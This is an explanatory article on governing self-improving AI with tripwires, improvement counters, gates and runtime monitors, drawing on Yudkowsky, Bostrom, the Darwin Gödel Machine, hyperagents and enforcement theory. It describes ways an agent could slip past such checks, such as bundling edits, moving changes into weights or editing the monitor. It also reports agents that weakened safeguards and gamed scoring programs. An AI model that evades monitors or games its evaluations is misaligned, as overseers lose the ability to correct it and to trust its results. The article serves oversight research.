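# Governing self-improving AI with behavioural rules that trigger a review of the program

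## Self-improving systems and rules that trigger a review

A self-improving system is an AI system that changes itself, or the system that will replace it, to perform better. It may change its code, tools, memory, training process or weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model responds. One proposal for governing such systems is to set limits in advance on what they may do or how fast they may change, and to stop them for human review whenever they exceed those limits. Part of the appeal is that people can apply the rules without understanding how the system works inside, much as a speed limit applies to every make of car. The comparison is limited, however, because a self-improving system can change its own workings while it operates and a car can't.

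### Three kinds of self-improvement

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technical work, divides an AI agent into a foundation model and a harness, either of which can change. The model does the reasoning. The harness is the surrounding program that organises calls to the model and holds the workflows, memory and tools.

An agent can improve by changing its harness while the model's weights stay the same. For example, a coding agent might keep failing because its editing tool puts new lines in the wrong place. If the agent writes a better tool and uses it from then on, it can fix bugs that it couldn't fix before. The change has to last to count as self-improvement. Liu and colleagues distinguish lasting improvement from merely correcting a draft answer, which leaves the agent with the same model and tools for the next task.

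A model can also help to change its own weights by supplying training material for a procedure that people wrote. In one such method, STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on a batch of problems, a filter keeps the good reasoning, and further training on it produces the next version, which repeats the process. Another, SPIN, trains each version by having it play against earlier ones.

An AI company can also use its models to help build their successors. The improvement then happens across an organisation, with people involved at several points, rather than within a single program that rewrites itself. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Chinese commentary, gives the example of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI said the model had played an important part in its own creation, because early versions helped to monitor and debug the training. The commentary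 also cites Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which the Gemini model proposes algorithms and automatic tests keep the better ones. Google has applied the results to chip design and AI training.

Edits to a harness are the easiest of these changes to supervise because they leave text that an engineer can read. An update to the weights produces a new list of numbers, which nobody can read in that way, and a company's new model contains thousands of changes mixed together.

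### When improvement becomes recursive

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good published the best-known statement of the worry about where self-improvement leads, quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, since that is one of those activities. It could therefore design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

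Good's argument needs the designer to get better at designing, and ordinary improvement does not guarantee that. Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; Φₖ)

where *X*ₖ is whatever changes in round *k*, Φₖ is the feedback on how well things went, and *I*ₖ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. If *I* stays fixed, the system may get better at its tasks for many rounds without getting any better at improving itself. Improvement becomes recursive when the improver is among the things that improve. STaR falls mostly short of this, because its procedure never changes, although a better model does write better training examples, so the edge is blurred.

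The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, draws a similar line between routine development and recursive self-improvement. Under the definition that opens its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a system must improve its own architecture, training process or code so that it becomes "meaningfully more capable", and the improved version must then make further improvements, in a compounding loop. By that definition, an agent that repairs hundreds of faults in a company's software is doing routine development, and so is one that finds a single speed-up that people then build on by hand. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series from the initiative, Jackson asks where routine development ends and, as a practical matter, which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

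Other definitions depend on whether people are still involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) likewise requires that the system propose, implement, evaluate and integrate the changes without human involvement. The Institute for Security and Technology, which defines the term by the loop, sees recursive self-improvement already emerging inside the leading companies. So a rule that read "stop when recursive self-improvement begins" might apply now or not for years, depending on the reviewer's definition.

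The institute also expects no single breakthrough moment, and reports no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. Conitzer (2026) goes further in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, arguing that clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes do not yet exist. Huxiu addresses the lack of a clear line with a five-level scale. On this scale, ordinary research assistance needs no extra restriction, while a system that proposes its own hypotheses and alters its own structure needs outside tests and limits on its resources. At the top level, unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement is in principle forbidden. The scale removes the need to identify one decisive moment, but someone must still specify which observations move a system from one level to the next.

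### How much AI research AI carries out

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code are a crude measure. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports another figure, which the company published in September. The share of research that Claude leads is harder to measure than the share of code it writes, but it is more relevant to self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* pairs this measure with two others, on how well people oversee the agents and on how computing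 power is used.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), which estimates the share of research tasks that agents complete without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise may not be due to improved ability alone.

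People still decide what AI agents research and how the results are scored. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

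In a more direct test of judgement, Anthropic also collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whose next step was better. The best model of April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time. A footnote reports that on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time, so the 64% figure does not show that models match researchers' judgement overall.

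Outside evidence supports this. Salvaggio describes a study that gave agents the research questions behind unpublished conference papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents could build the experimental machinery, but they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people still direct. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to answer, from inside Anthropic, the separate question of how much all this speeds up the research as a whole.

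### The five parts of the scheme

A rule that triggers a review has five parts: a measured quantity, a limit, a monitor, a stop and a review. Suppose a company lets the coding agent from the earlier example keep editing its own harness.

The measured quantity is the number of lines the agent changes in its own program each day, and the limit is 500. Each night the monitor, a small separate program, compares the agent's program with the previous night's copy and counts the lines that differ. If the count is above 500, the monitor stops the agent by suspending it. In the review, an engineer reads the changes and decides whether to restart the agent, repair it, restore the previous night's version or shut it down permanently.

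One night the count is 640, and the agent stops. The engineer finds that it has only renamed a variable everywhere it occurs, and restarts the agent. This is a *false alarm*, a stop when nothing was wrong. A week later the agent changes one line, which switches off the log of the commands it runs. The count is 1, so the agent keeps running. This is a *miss*, a harmful change that caused no stop.

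Lowering the limit to 50 lines would produce many more false alarms and still miss the one-line change. Only a limit of zero would catch it, and then every edit would trigger a review. Changing the limit can't fix this problem, because the number of lines is a poor indicator of harm.

Even a much better quantity leaves a trade-off between false alarms and missed harmful changes. Suppose a monitor stops 80% of harmful changes and only 5% of harmless ones, and an agent makes ten harmful changes and 1,000 harmless ones. The engineer then has to review 58 stops, 50 of them false alarms, and two harmful changes still go through. Reviewers who find nothing wrong about six times out of seven will be tempted to read faster. They may have little choice, since human code review has already become a bottleneck, according to Anthropic.

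A *tripwire* is a behavioural rule whose breach stops the system automatically or forces a decision that people agreed on beforehand. The first proposed tripwires limited how fast or how much a system may improve. A *gate* is stricter because every modification has to pass a check before it takes effect. An automated Claude reviewer acts as something like a gate for Anthropic's own code, reading each proposed change before it merges. When the company ran the reviewer over past changes, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. That is a real gain on a hard sample, since all of those bugs had passed the existing checks, but about two thirds would have gone through again.

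Proposals are most often vague about the stop and the review. In its discussion of pausing AI development, Anthropic notes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. In the example, the engineer alone adjudicates and lifts the stop, with no written standard for when the agent may start again.

### Behaviour, ability and aims

Unlike the 500-line rule, which concerns what the agent does, a rule about ability concerns what it could do. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A company could set a limit on that score, and several have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they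 have said they will add safeguards or stop.

A system can trigger one kind of rule without triggering the other. A highly capable agent that nobody has asked to edit its harness exceeds the ability limit but stays well below the 500-line limit, while a less capable one may rewrite half its program every night without improving. An ability test can give warning before any harm occurs, but it relies on the system showing its full ability during the test. A behavioural rule avoids this problem because it responds to what the system does, but this also means it can't trigger a review until the system has acted.

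Another approach is to try to give the system good aims. If this succeeded completely, a tripwire would have little to catch. The case for an outside rule is that the attempt might not succeed, or its results might not last. Anthropic raises the possibility that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. A line count is the same whatever the agent was trying to achieve, so people can apply the rule without knowing the agent's aims. But an agent with bad aims will also pass every nightly check if its line count stays within the limit.

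So far, the agent in the example has changed its program but left the scheme alone. A real agent might move its improvements from code into weights, where a line count would not detect them. It might become able to do in 50 lines what once took 500. It might also edit the monitor. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in an incident report of 20 October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The engineer who conducts the review may also depend on a later version of the same model to explain what the changes do. Which of the five parts can people still rely on when the agent keeps changing?

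## Limits on how fast or how much a system may improve

### The improvements counter

Even when an agent can change almost anything about itself, people can still try to measure how quickly it changes. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit, based a tripwire on that measurement. He was worried about a "hard takeoff", or very rapid intelligence explosion. He had in mind Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented and revised its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought the chance of Eurisko taking off had been tiny, but that if it had, nothing in its design would have guided what happened next.

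Yudkowsky's proposal is for an imaginary program of the same type. A counter goes up by one whenever the program creates or improves a heuristic, successfully adjusts a parameter or makes a discovery. On an average day it makes 1,000 such improvements. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, a second module pages the programmers, saves the program's state and shuts it down. The module checks the count at every improvement because, as he put it, "A lot can happen in an hour," and each check takes almost no computation.

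Yudkowsky then softened this rule because he thought an immediate shutdown was an overreaction. The revised version alerts the programmers at 10,000 improvements. At 50,000, the program keeps running but stops trying to improve itself, and it shuts down only if the count reaches 51,000. The extra 1,000 allow for learning that continues automatically. Yudkowsky also thought it safer to keep the program running because its programmers could use its help with the many things they would have to do before restarting it.

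He expected almost every alert to be a false alarm about a takeoff, since a sudden burst of improvement may end at once. But he thought the programmers should be there to watch even a harmless burst, rather than find an unrecognisable program in the morning, so stopping the system can be useful even when no takeoff is under way.

Yudkowsky named two weaknesses of the counter. It treats all improvements alike, so it would miss a takeoff that came from a few very good ones. It would also miss a program that became dangerous within its first 50,000 improvements. He still thought the counter would provide 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort.

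A variant limits the number of improvements that no human has validated, instead of the number made in 24 hours. A programmer validates improvements by pressing a switch, which might mean that everything looked fine up to half an hour ago. If the programmers press it at the end of each working day, a program making 1,000 improvements a day stays well below the limit. They can even take two weeks off, during which about 14,000 unvalidated improvements would build up.

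The two versions behave differently when improvement speeds up. Suppose the program makes 1,000 improvements on the first day and twice as many each day as the day before, at a steady pace within each day.

| Day | Improvements that day | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 31,000 |
| 6 | 32,000 | 63,000 |
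| 7 | 64,000 | 127,000 |

The 24-hour counter fires early in the afternoon of the seventh day, when the previous 24 hours first contain 50,000 improvements. By then the program has made about 99,000 in total, 63,000 of them before that day began. If nobody has validated any improvements, the variant fires on the afternoon of the sixth day, at exactly 50,000. It stops the program almost a day earlier, after about half as many improvements.

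The variant also catches a program that improves quickly at a steady rate, because it in effect limits how far the program can move from the last version that a person approved. At 49,000 improvements a day, a program would change 343,000 times in a week without triggering the 24-hour counter, which limits only its speed. The variant would stop it early on the second day.

That second limit is useful only if approval follows a real review. If a programmer presses the switch before each 50,000 is up, the limit never triggers, even if the programmer has checked nothing. Reviewers will be more tempted to approve without looking as their workload grows, and in this example it doubles every day.

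Both versions also depend on someone deciding what counts as one improvement. The program could combine a hundred small edits into one large one, or improve a part of its code that the counter doesn't cover. Yudkowsky mentions such "invisible self-improvements" and replies that an AI that understood the purpose of the rule would report them. The AI might also delete the counter because it looked like a bug, and this risk depends partly on where the rule is stored. He calls the device "only a makeshift safeguard" but recommends it for every recursively self-improving system.

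### Room for delay

A limit set at the dangerous level triggers a stop too late, because the system keeps improving until the stop takes effect. Suppose a system becomes dangerous when its score on some measure of ability reaches 1,600. The score doubles every six hours, and stopping the system takes a day. If the score is 100 when the stop begins, it will double four times and reach 1,600 before the stop takes effect. So the limit can be no higher than 100, one sixteenth of the dangerous level.

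More generally, if *D* is the dangerous level, *T* the time the measure takes to double and *d* the delay before the system stops, the highest safe limit is

*L* = *D* / 2^(*d*/*T*)

The margin is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the measure doubled every three hours instead of six, the limit would have to be 1/256 of the dangerous level.

The delay includes the time between checks, the time people take to respond and the time the system takes to halt. Yudkowsky's design shortens all three by checking at every improvement and stopping the program automatically. In the earlier example of a coding agent, a problem could go undetected for almost 24 hours because the line count runs nightly. At a six-hour doubling time, that delay alone would use up the whole factor of 16.

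The limit also has to be higher than the system's normal fluctuations, or they will trigger it constantly. Yudkowsky's limit is 50 times the normal daily rate. With a delay of four doublings, it would protect people only if danger began at 800 times the normal rate or more. Nobody knows at what rate such a program would become dangerous, and as with the count of lines, there may be no specific number at which danger begins.

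### Tripwires on behaviour, ability and content

A rule can instead measure ability directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included tripwires of this sort in a wider set of controls on what an AI can do. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, described them as mechanisms that automatically detect and react to "containment failure or attempted transgression". John Danaher's 2014 summary of the chapter for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, lists three types:

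- *Behavioural tripwires* are detectors around a confined AI that pick up any attempt to get out, such as a radio signal.
- *Ability tripwires* are regular tests. The developers shut the project down if the AI shows a new ability, improves unusually fast at some skill or comes close to a set threshold.
- *Content tripwires* monitor the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, for instance in how it represents its final goals.

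Yudkowsky's counter is closest to an ability tripwire because it responds to the speed of improvement, but it counts changes and doesn't test their results. A test could catch the single brilliant improvement that the counter misses, if someone ran it soon enough. Content tripwires would check for a change in the system's goals, but they require people to know what a goal looks like inside the system.

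*Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, adds that developers would run these tests without the system's knowledge. They might also set up "honey pots", tempting opportunities that only an AI with bad aims would take.

Bostrom regarded tripwires as useful mainly during development and alongside other methods. One of his reasons, in Danaher's account, is that an advanced AI could get around a tripwire in a way nobody anticipated. Developers may also lose patience with a tripwire that keeps interrupting their work, and undermine it. This is a serious difficulty for the counter, because Yudkowsky expected nearly every alert to be false, and a team that has restarted its program forty times without finding anything will be inclined to raise the limit.

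Bostrom argued that some method of control must be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be powerful enough to resist. If a tripwire fires too late, people may therefore be unable to stop the system.

Even a stop that works perfectly leaves the developers with an AI they can't safely use. *Superintelligence 13* compares tripwires to slowing AI research, which helps by giving people time to find something better. Meanwhile, a less careful developer may overtake the one who stopped. *Superintelligence 13* also acknowledges that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might still be useful enough to help people reach a safer position.

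*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) describes an AI whose goal is to be shut down. Its developers put barriers in the way of shutdown and remove them once the AI has done its work. If the AI shut itself down early, the developers would learn that it could get past the barriers, so its goal would act as a tripwire.

### Triggering on the slope of improvement

Both the counter and an ability threshold need someone to choose a number. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derived one from the mathematics of growth. They ask how the speed of improvement changes as a system becomes more capable. If *I* is the system's capability and d*I*/d*t* the rate at which it improves, the basic model is

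d*I*/d*t* = *a* *I*ᵖ

where *a* sets the overall pace and *p* says how strongly improvement feeds on itself. When *p* = 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives ordinary exponential growth. When *p* is above 1, improvement rises more than proportionally with capability. Jafari and colleagues prove that if d*I*/d*t* is at least *a* *I*ᵖ with *p* > 1, capability reaches infinity no later than the time

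*I*(0)^(1−*p*) / (*a*(*p* − 1))

where *I*(0) is its starting level. If *p* is 1 or less and *a* stays bounded, this can't happen.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and *a* is 0.1, with time in months. With *p* = 1, capability doubles about every seven months for as long as the model holds. With *p* = 2, the first doubling takes five months, the second two and a half and the third one and a quarter, and the formula gives infinity at ten months. No real system would reach infinity, but shrinking doubling times are a useful warning sign. Jafari and colleagues also work out how limits on electrical power, memory and data bandwidth can rule out runaway growth.

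Shrinking doubling times also change the margin needed to allow for delay. In the example with *p* = 2, capability reaches 10 at nine months, one month before it becomes infinite in the model. If stopping the system takes a month, the limit must therefore be below 10, however high the dangerous level is. A fixed safety factor such as one sixteenth would not be enough.

To estimate *p*, an operator logs capability over time, plots the logarithm of the rate of improvement against the logarithm of capability, and measures the slope of the line. A slope of 2 means that when capability rises by 1%, the rate of improvement rises by about 2%. The operator keeps refitting the line to recent data, and an alarm goes off when the slope exceeds 1 by more than statistical error can explain. The operator can then cap the power supply, slow the jobs down or hold new versions back for evaluation, and the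 system can shut down automatically if it crosses a set threshold.

The condition for runaway growth is clear, but it defines danger poorly. A test based on it can rule out one mathematical form of explosion while a system becomes dangerous through ordinary exponential growth. In the worked example of the improvements counter, each day's output equals the previous total plus 1,000. The program starts the sixth day at 31,000 and adds 32,000, then starts the seventh at 63,000 and adds 64,000. If the total stands for capability, the rate rises slightly less than proportionally, so the slope stays just below 1. A slope trigger would never fire, although the 24-hour counter stops the program within a week. Growth that doubled every six hours would not set off the slope trigger either.

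The slope also depends on where the capability scale puts zero. Jafari and colleagues build their measure from benchmark losses, which record how badly a model does on a fixed set of tasks, and set zero at a chosen reference date. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the slope unchanged, but adding the same number to each does not, so their statement that the choice of scale doesn't affect the slope is only partly true. For example, a score that grows exponentially has a slope of exactly 1. If ten points are added to every score, the slope is 1.5 when the original score is 20, and the system appears to be running away even though it hasn't changed. Companies that limit the speed of their own research also have to choose a measure.

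The trigger also needs a lot of data. For an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 1.2, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the paper's formula requires about 155 effectively independent readings if the logarithms of capability and the rate vary equally over the window. That is five months of daily benchmark runs. If the logarithm of capability varies only half as much as that of the rate, the formula requires about 620 readings. A shorter window gives a quicker answer but usually contains less variation, so it requires more readings.

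The test assumes that the slope is 1 or less, so it raises no alarm when the data are too noisy to show otherwise. Jafari and colleagues partly make up for this by requiring a separate check against physical limits before anyone declares the system safe. Their work is entirely mathematical. They did not try the trigger on a running system or describe the design of the controls in detail.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

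Working systems that modify themselves look quite different from the program Yudkowsky imagined. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so the Darwin version tries a change and tests the result.

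The run begins with one simple agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The model's weights never change. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests whether the new agent can still edit a program by giving it ten coding tasks, and more if it does well. Agents that still work enter the archive, including many that score worse than their parents.

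After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The gains persisted when Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both agents. The original then solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%.

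The experiment also tested whether self-improvement mattered by having the original agent make all the modifications. Progress soon levelled off. So part of the gain came from improved agents being better at improving agents, though the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed.

Counting improvements would have been almost useless here. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and produced roughly six new agents a day, so a limit of 50 times that rate would never have been reached. Yet the share of tasks solved more than doubled. This is the first weakness Yudkowsky named, since each modification was a substantial piece of engineering and a few good ones produced most of the gain.

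A strict gate that rejected every drop in performance would have had a different drawback, because it would have ended the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent. Twice in that line, a new version scored below its parent, but its descendants later outscored all earlier versions.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored their performance and code changes, and recorded every agent's parent. They report no evidence of harmful behaviour. Their safeguards do not include a limit on improvement, although the fixed number of rounds capped how much could happen in one run.

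### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed, hand-written step that gave an agent instructions on what to improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both agents. Because the meta agent also modifies itself, the system meets Liu and colleagues' condition for recursion, which is that the part making the improvements can itself be improved.

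On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the hyperagents' median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the earlier system. They also improved outside coding. When they predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers, their score on test papers rose from 0% to 71%, though the 0% is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. When they wrote reward functions, which define what a simulated robot is trained to do, their score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

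A transfer experiment gives the clearest evidence that the improver itself got better. The researchers took hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics and gave them the unfamiliar task of producing agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They held the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much the best new agent had gained. The median gain was zero with the original meta agent and 0.630 with the transferred hyperagents. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620 and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent's ability to make improvements.

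Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet established self-accelerating improvement. When they let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds on the mathematics task, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and the untrained ones 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Without being asked, the hyperagents invented a performance tracker that records each generation's score and compares the average of the latest five generations with that of the previous five. A slope-based trigger would need much the same data. But the tracker is part of the program that the hyperagent can rewrite, so a monitor would need its own copy of the scores. In the main experiments, the researchers kept the evaluation and the selection of parents outside the hyperagent's control, partly for safety. They warn that systems like this could evolve much faster than people can audit them.

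### Holding back abnormally large gains

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that has a kind of rule about improvement that the other two lack. The agent has two parts. The *genome* contains everything the system may change about itself, such as prompts, tools, stored lessons and the procedure for proposing changes. The *kernel*, which the agents can't write to, contains the scoring programs, the budget, the archive and a gate.

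A meta agent proposes one change to the genome at a time and predicts what the change will fix. The gate first checks that the change touches at most 12 files and no kernel files. It then tests the new version on two sets of tasks, one held out from development. The change takes effect only if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the new version costs at most 1.5 times as much as the current one. If the gain is larger than 0.3, the gate holds the change until a human has reviewed it.

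Unlike a counter, this rule measures the size of an improvement. It also makes sense without any theory of takeoff, because an abnormally large gain may be a real leap in ability or a sign that the agent has found a fault in the scoring, and a person should look at it either way. The change stays out of the running system during the review, so the margin for delay matters much less. The reviewer can take a week without the system building on the change.

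Ganesan reports no case in which the gate parked a change. The gate graded only one change that the system had derived itself, a set of four lessons drawn from earlier runs. The lessons raised the score on the first set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the held-out score at 1.000, but they doubled the cost, so the gate rejected them. The parking rule could not have applied on those tasks anyway, because the maximum score is 1 and a version that already scores 0.927 can gain at most 0.073. Once a system scores above 0.7, a limit of 0.3 on gains has no effect until someone supplies harder tasks.

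The Infinity Machine produced new research, including four results beyond the published state of the art in quantum information, for about $180 in model usage. Its original, unmodified genome produced all of them. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

Any rule about gains depends on accurate scores, and the agents gamed lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single iteration. In two of those cases, the agents' notes disclosed what they were doing before the operator noticed it in the scores. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat the solution they started from, but eight of these gained wholly or partly because of a scoring program that Ganesan later fixed. These runs were attempts at research problems and did not change the genome, but a gate that grades self-modifications carries the same risk, and the parking rule would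 let through a false gain of 0.2.

In the system's autonomous mode, an agent chooses the research problem and writes the scoring program itself. Normally a human has to approve a scoring program written by an agent. Here three machine checks replace that approval:

- The kernel runs the scoring program on cases with known answers.
- A separate agent looks for invalid solutions that the program would accept, and the kernel tries each of them.
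- After the search, another agent that has never seen the scoring program writes its own checker and tests the final result.

Ganesan ran this mode three times, and each run tied the best known result. In the first run, the second check rejected a task because the record to beat was out of date. In another run, all three checks passed a scoring program that ranked worse solutions above better ones. They had tested whether the program accepted valid solutions, but not whether it gave better ones higher scores. If that run had produced a real advance, the system would have treated it as a step backwards, and a limit on large gains would not have detected it.

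The gate also covers only changes the system proposes for itself. According to Ganesan, the most consequential changes to the harness came from the operator, who worked with an AI coding assistant. When the search strategies for mathematics and machine learning failed, the operator rewrote them by hand, and the next sessions produced some of the best results. Those changes went into the kernel, where the gate did not apply.

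## What a monitor can detect by watching behaviour

Yudkowsky's counter and the 500-line rule both use an outside monitor that observes what a program has done and stops it at a limit. Computer scientists who study security software have worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. Their answer depends on the form of the rule, so it holds however capable the program is, as long as the program can't interfere with the monitor.

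### Traces, safety and liveness

An *execution trace* is a step-by-step record of one run of a program. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) write it as an infinite sequence of states, *s*₀*s*₁*s*₂…, where each state after the first results from a single action in the previous state. If the program ends, the last state repeats forever. For the coding agent in the earlier example, a trace might begin with opening a file, changing a line and running the tests. A *property* is the set of traces that a rule allows. A program has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

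A *safety property* requires that some bad thing never happens. The word is a technical term here. "The agent never opens a file on a Tuesday" is a safety property, although nobody would be in danger if the agent broke it. What matters is how a breach shows. If a trace σ breaks the rule *P*, there must be a step *i* by which the breach has already happened, and nothing that follows can undo it:

if σ ∉ *P*, then for some *i*, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every continuation τ

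where σ[..*i*] is the trace up to step *i*. "Never delete the log" fits this definition. An engineer may restore the log from a backup, but the trace still contains the deletion.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as "someone eventually reviews every edit". A monitor can never report a breach of this rule, because a run can still satisfy it however badly it has gone so far. Even if an edit has waited a year for review, someone may review it tomorrow. Adding a deadline, as in "someone reviews every edit within 24 hours", makes the rule a safety property, because a monitor can report a breach as soon as an edit has gone 24 hours without review.

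Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, a rule might require that an agent change nothing until an engineer approves, and that an engineer eventually approve. The safety part is that no change comes before approval, and the liveness part is that approval eventually comes. In general, the safety part is the strictest safety property that allows everything the original rule allows, and for a pure liveness rule it forbids nothing.

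### Why a monitor that can only halt enforces only safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered mechanisms that observe the steps of a running program and end the run when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most of the protections in an operating system work like this. These mechanisms have no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that they can enforce safety properties and nothing more. The argument has three steps:

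1. The monitor observes one run and has to judge it on its own. It therefore can't enforce a rule under which the verdict on one run depends on what happens in others.
2. The monitor has no knowledge of the future. Suppose the run so far breaks the rule, but a later step would make up for it. The program might stop before taking that step, so the monitor has to end the run now. By rejecting a stretch of behaviour, it also rejects every possible continuation.
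3. The monitor has to act at some definite moment. If it rejects a run at all, it does so after a finite number of steps.

Every forbidden run therefore begins with a finite series of steps that no later behaviour can make acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property.

In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service online. A monitor can then stop the seller from doing anything except deliver it, but it can't make the seller deliver, because a seller who does nothing takes no forbidden step. Similarly, a monitor can freeze an agent until a review takes place, but it can't make anyone carry out the review.

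A monitor also can't enforce every safety property by halting the program. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. Time keeps passing after the program halts, so the monitor can't prevent a breach. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, halting works. Basin and colleagues (2012) added this to the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. This distinction matters less for a tripwire, which may stop the system after a breach, than for a gate, which has to act before one.

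Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, later found that the original result gives only an upper bound, since it admits some rules that no monitor can enforce. They also separated two often confused reasons for failure. A monitor may be unable to observe the events that matter, or it may observe them all and still be unable to compute whether they break the rule.

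The theory assumes that the program can't alter the monitor and that the monitor receives every relevant step. Both are harder to guarantee when the program can modify itself.

People who can't check the rule they want can still enforce a stricter one that they can check, but they will also stop some harmless runs. At the extreme, a rule that allows no runs prevents every breach of every safety property.

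A mechanism that can hold actions back can enforce more rules than one that can only halt. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), which applies the theory to AI agents that send emails and move money, discusses the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. This rule is not a safety property, but a mechanism can enforce it by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must allow or block each payment immediately can't enforce the rule, because it can't take a payment back. Modifications are easier to hold than payments, because a gate like the Infinity Machine's can keep them out of the running system until someone approves them.

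### Five candidate rules

| Rule | Does a finite stretch of one run show a breach? |
|---|---|
| No more than 50 unreviewed edits | Yes, at the 51st edit |
| No network access | Yes, at the first connection |
| No spending above a set sum | Yes, at the payment that passes the sum |
| Remains honest | Only to a monitor that could observe what the system believes |
| Would act the same if unobserved | No, because a comparison takes at least two runs |

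A monitor can check the rule on edits with a simple counter that goes up by one for each edit and resets to zero at each review. A late review doesn't cancel a breach, because 51 edits had already accumulated without one.

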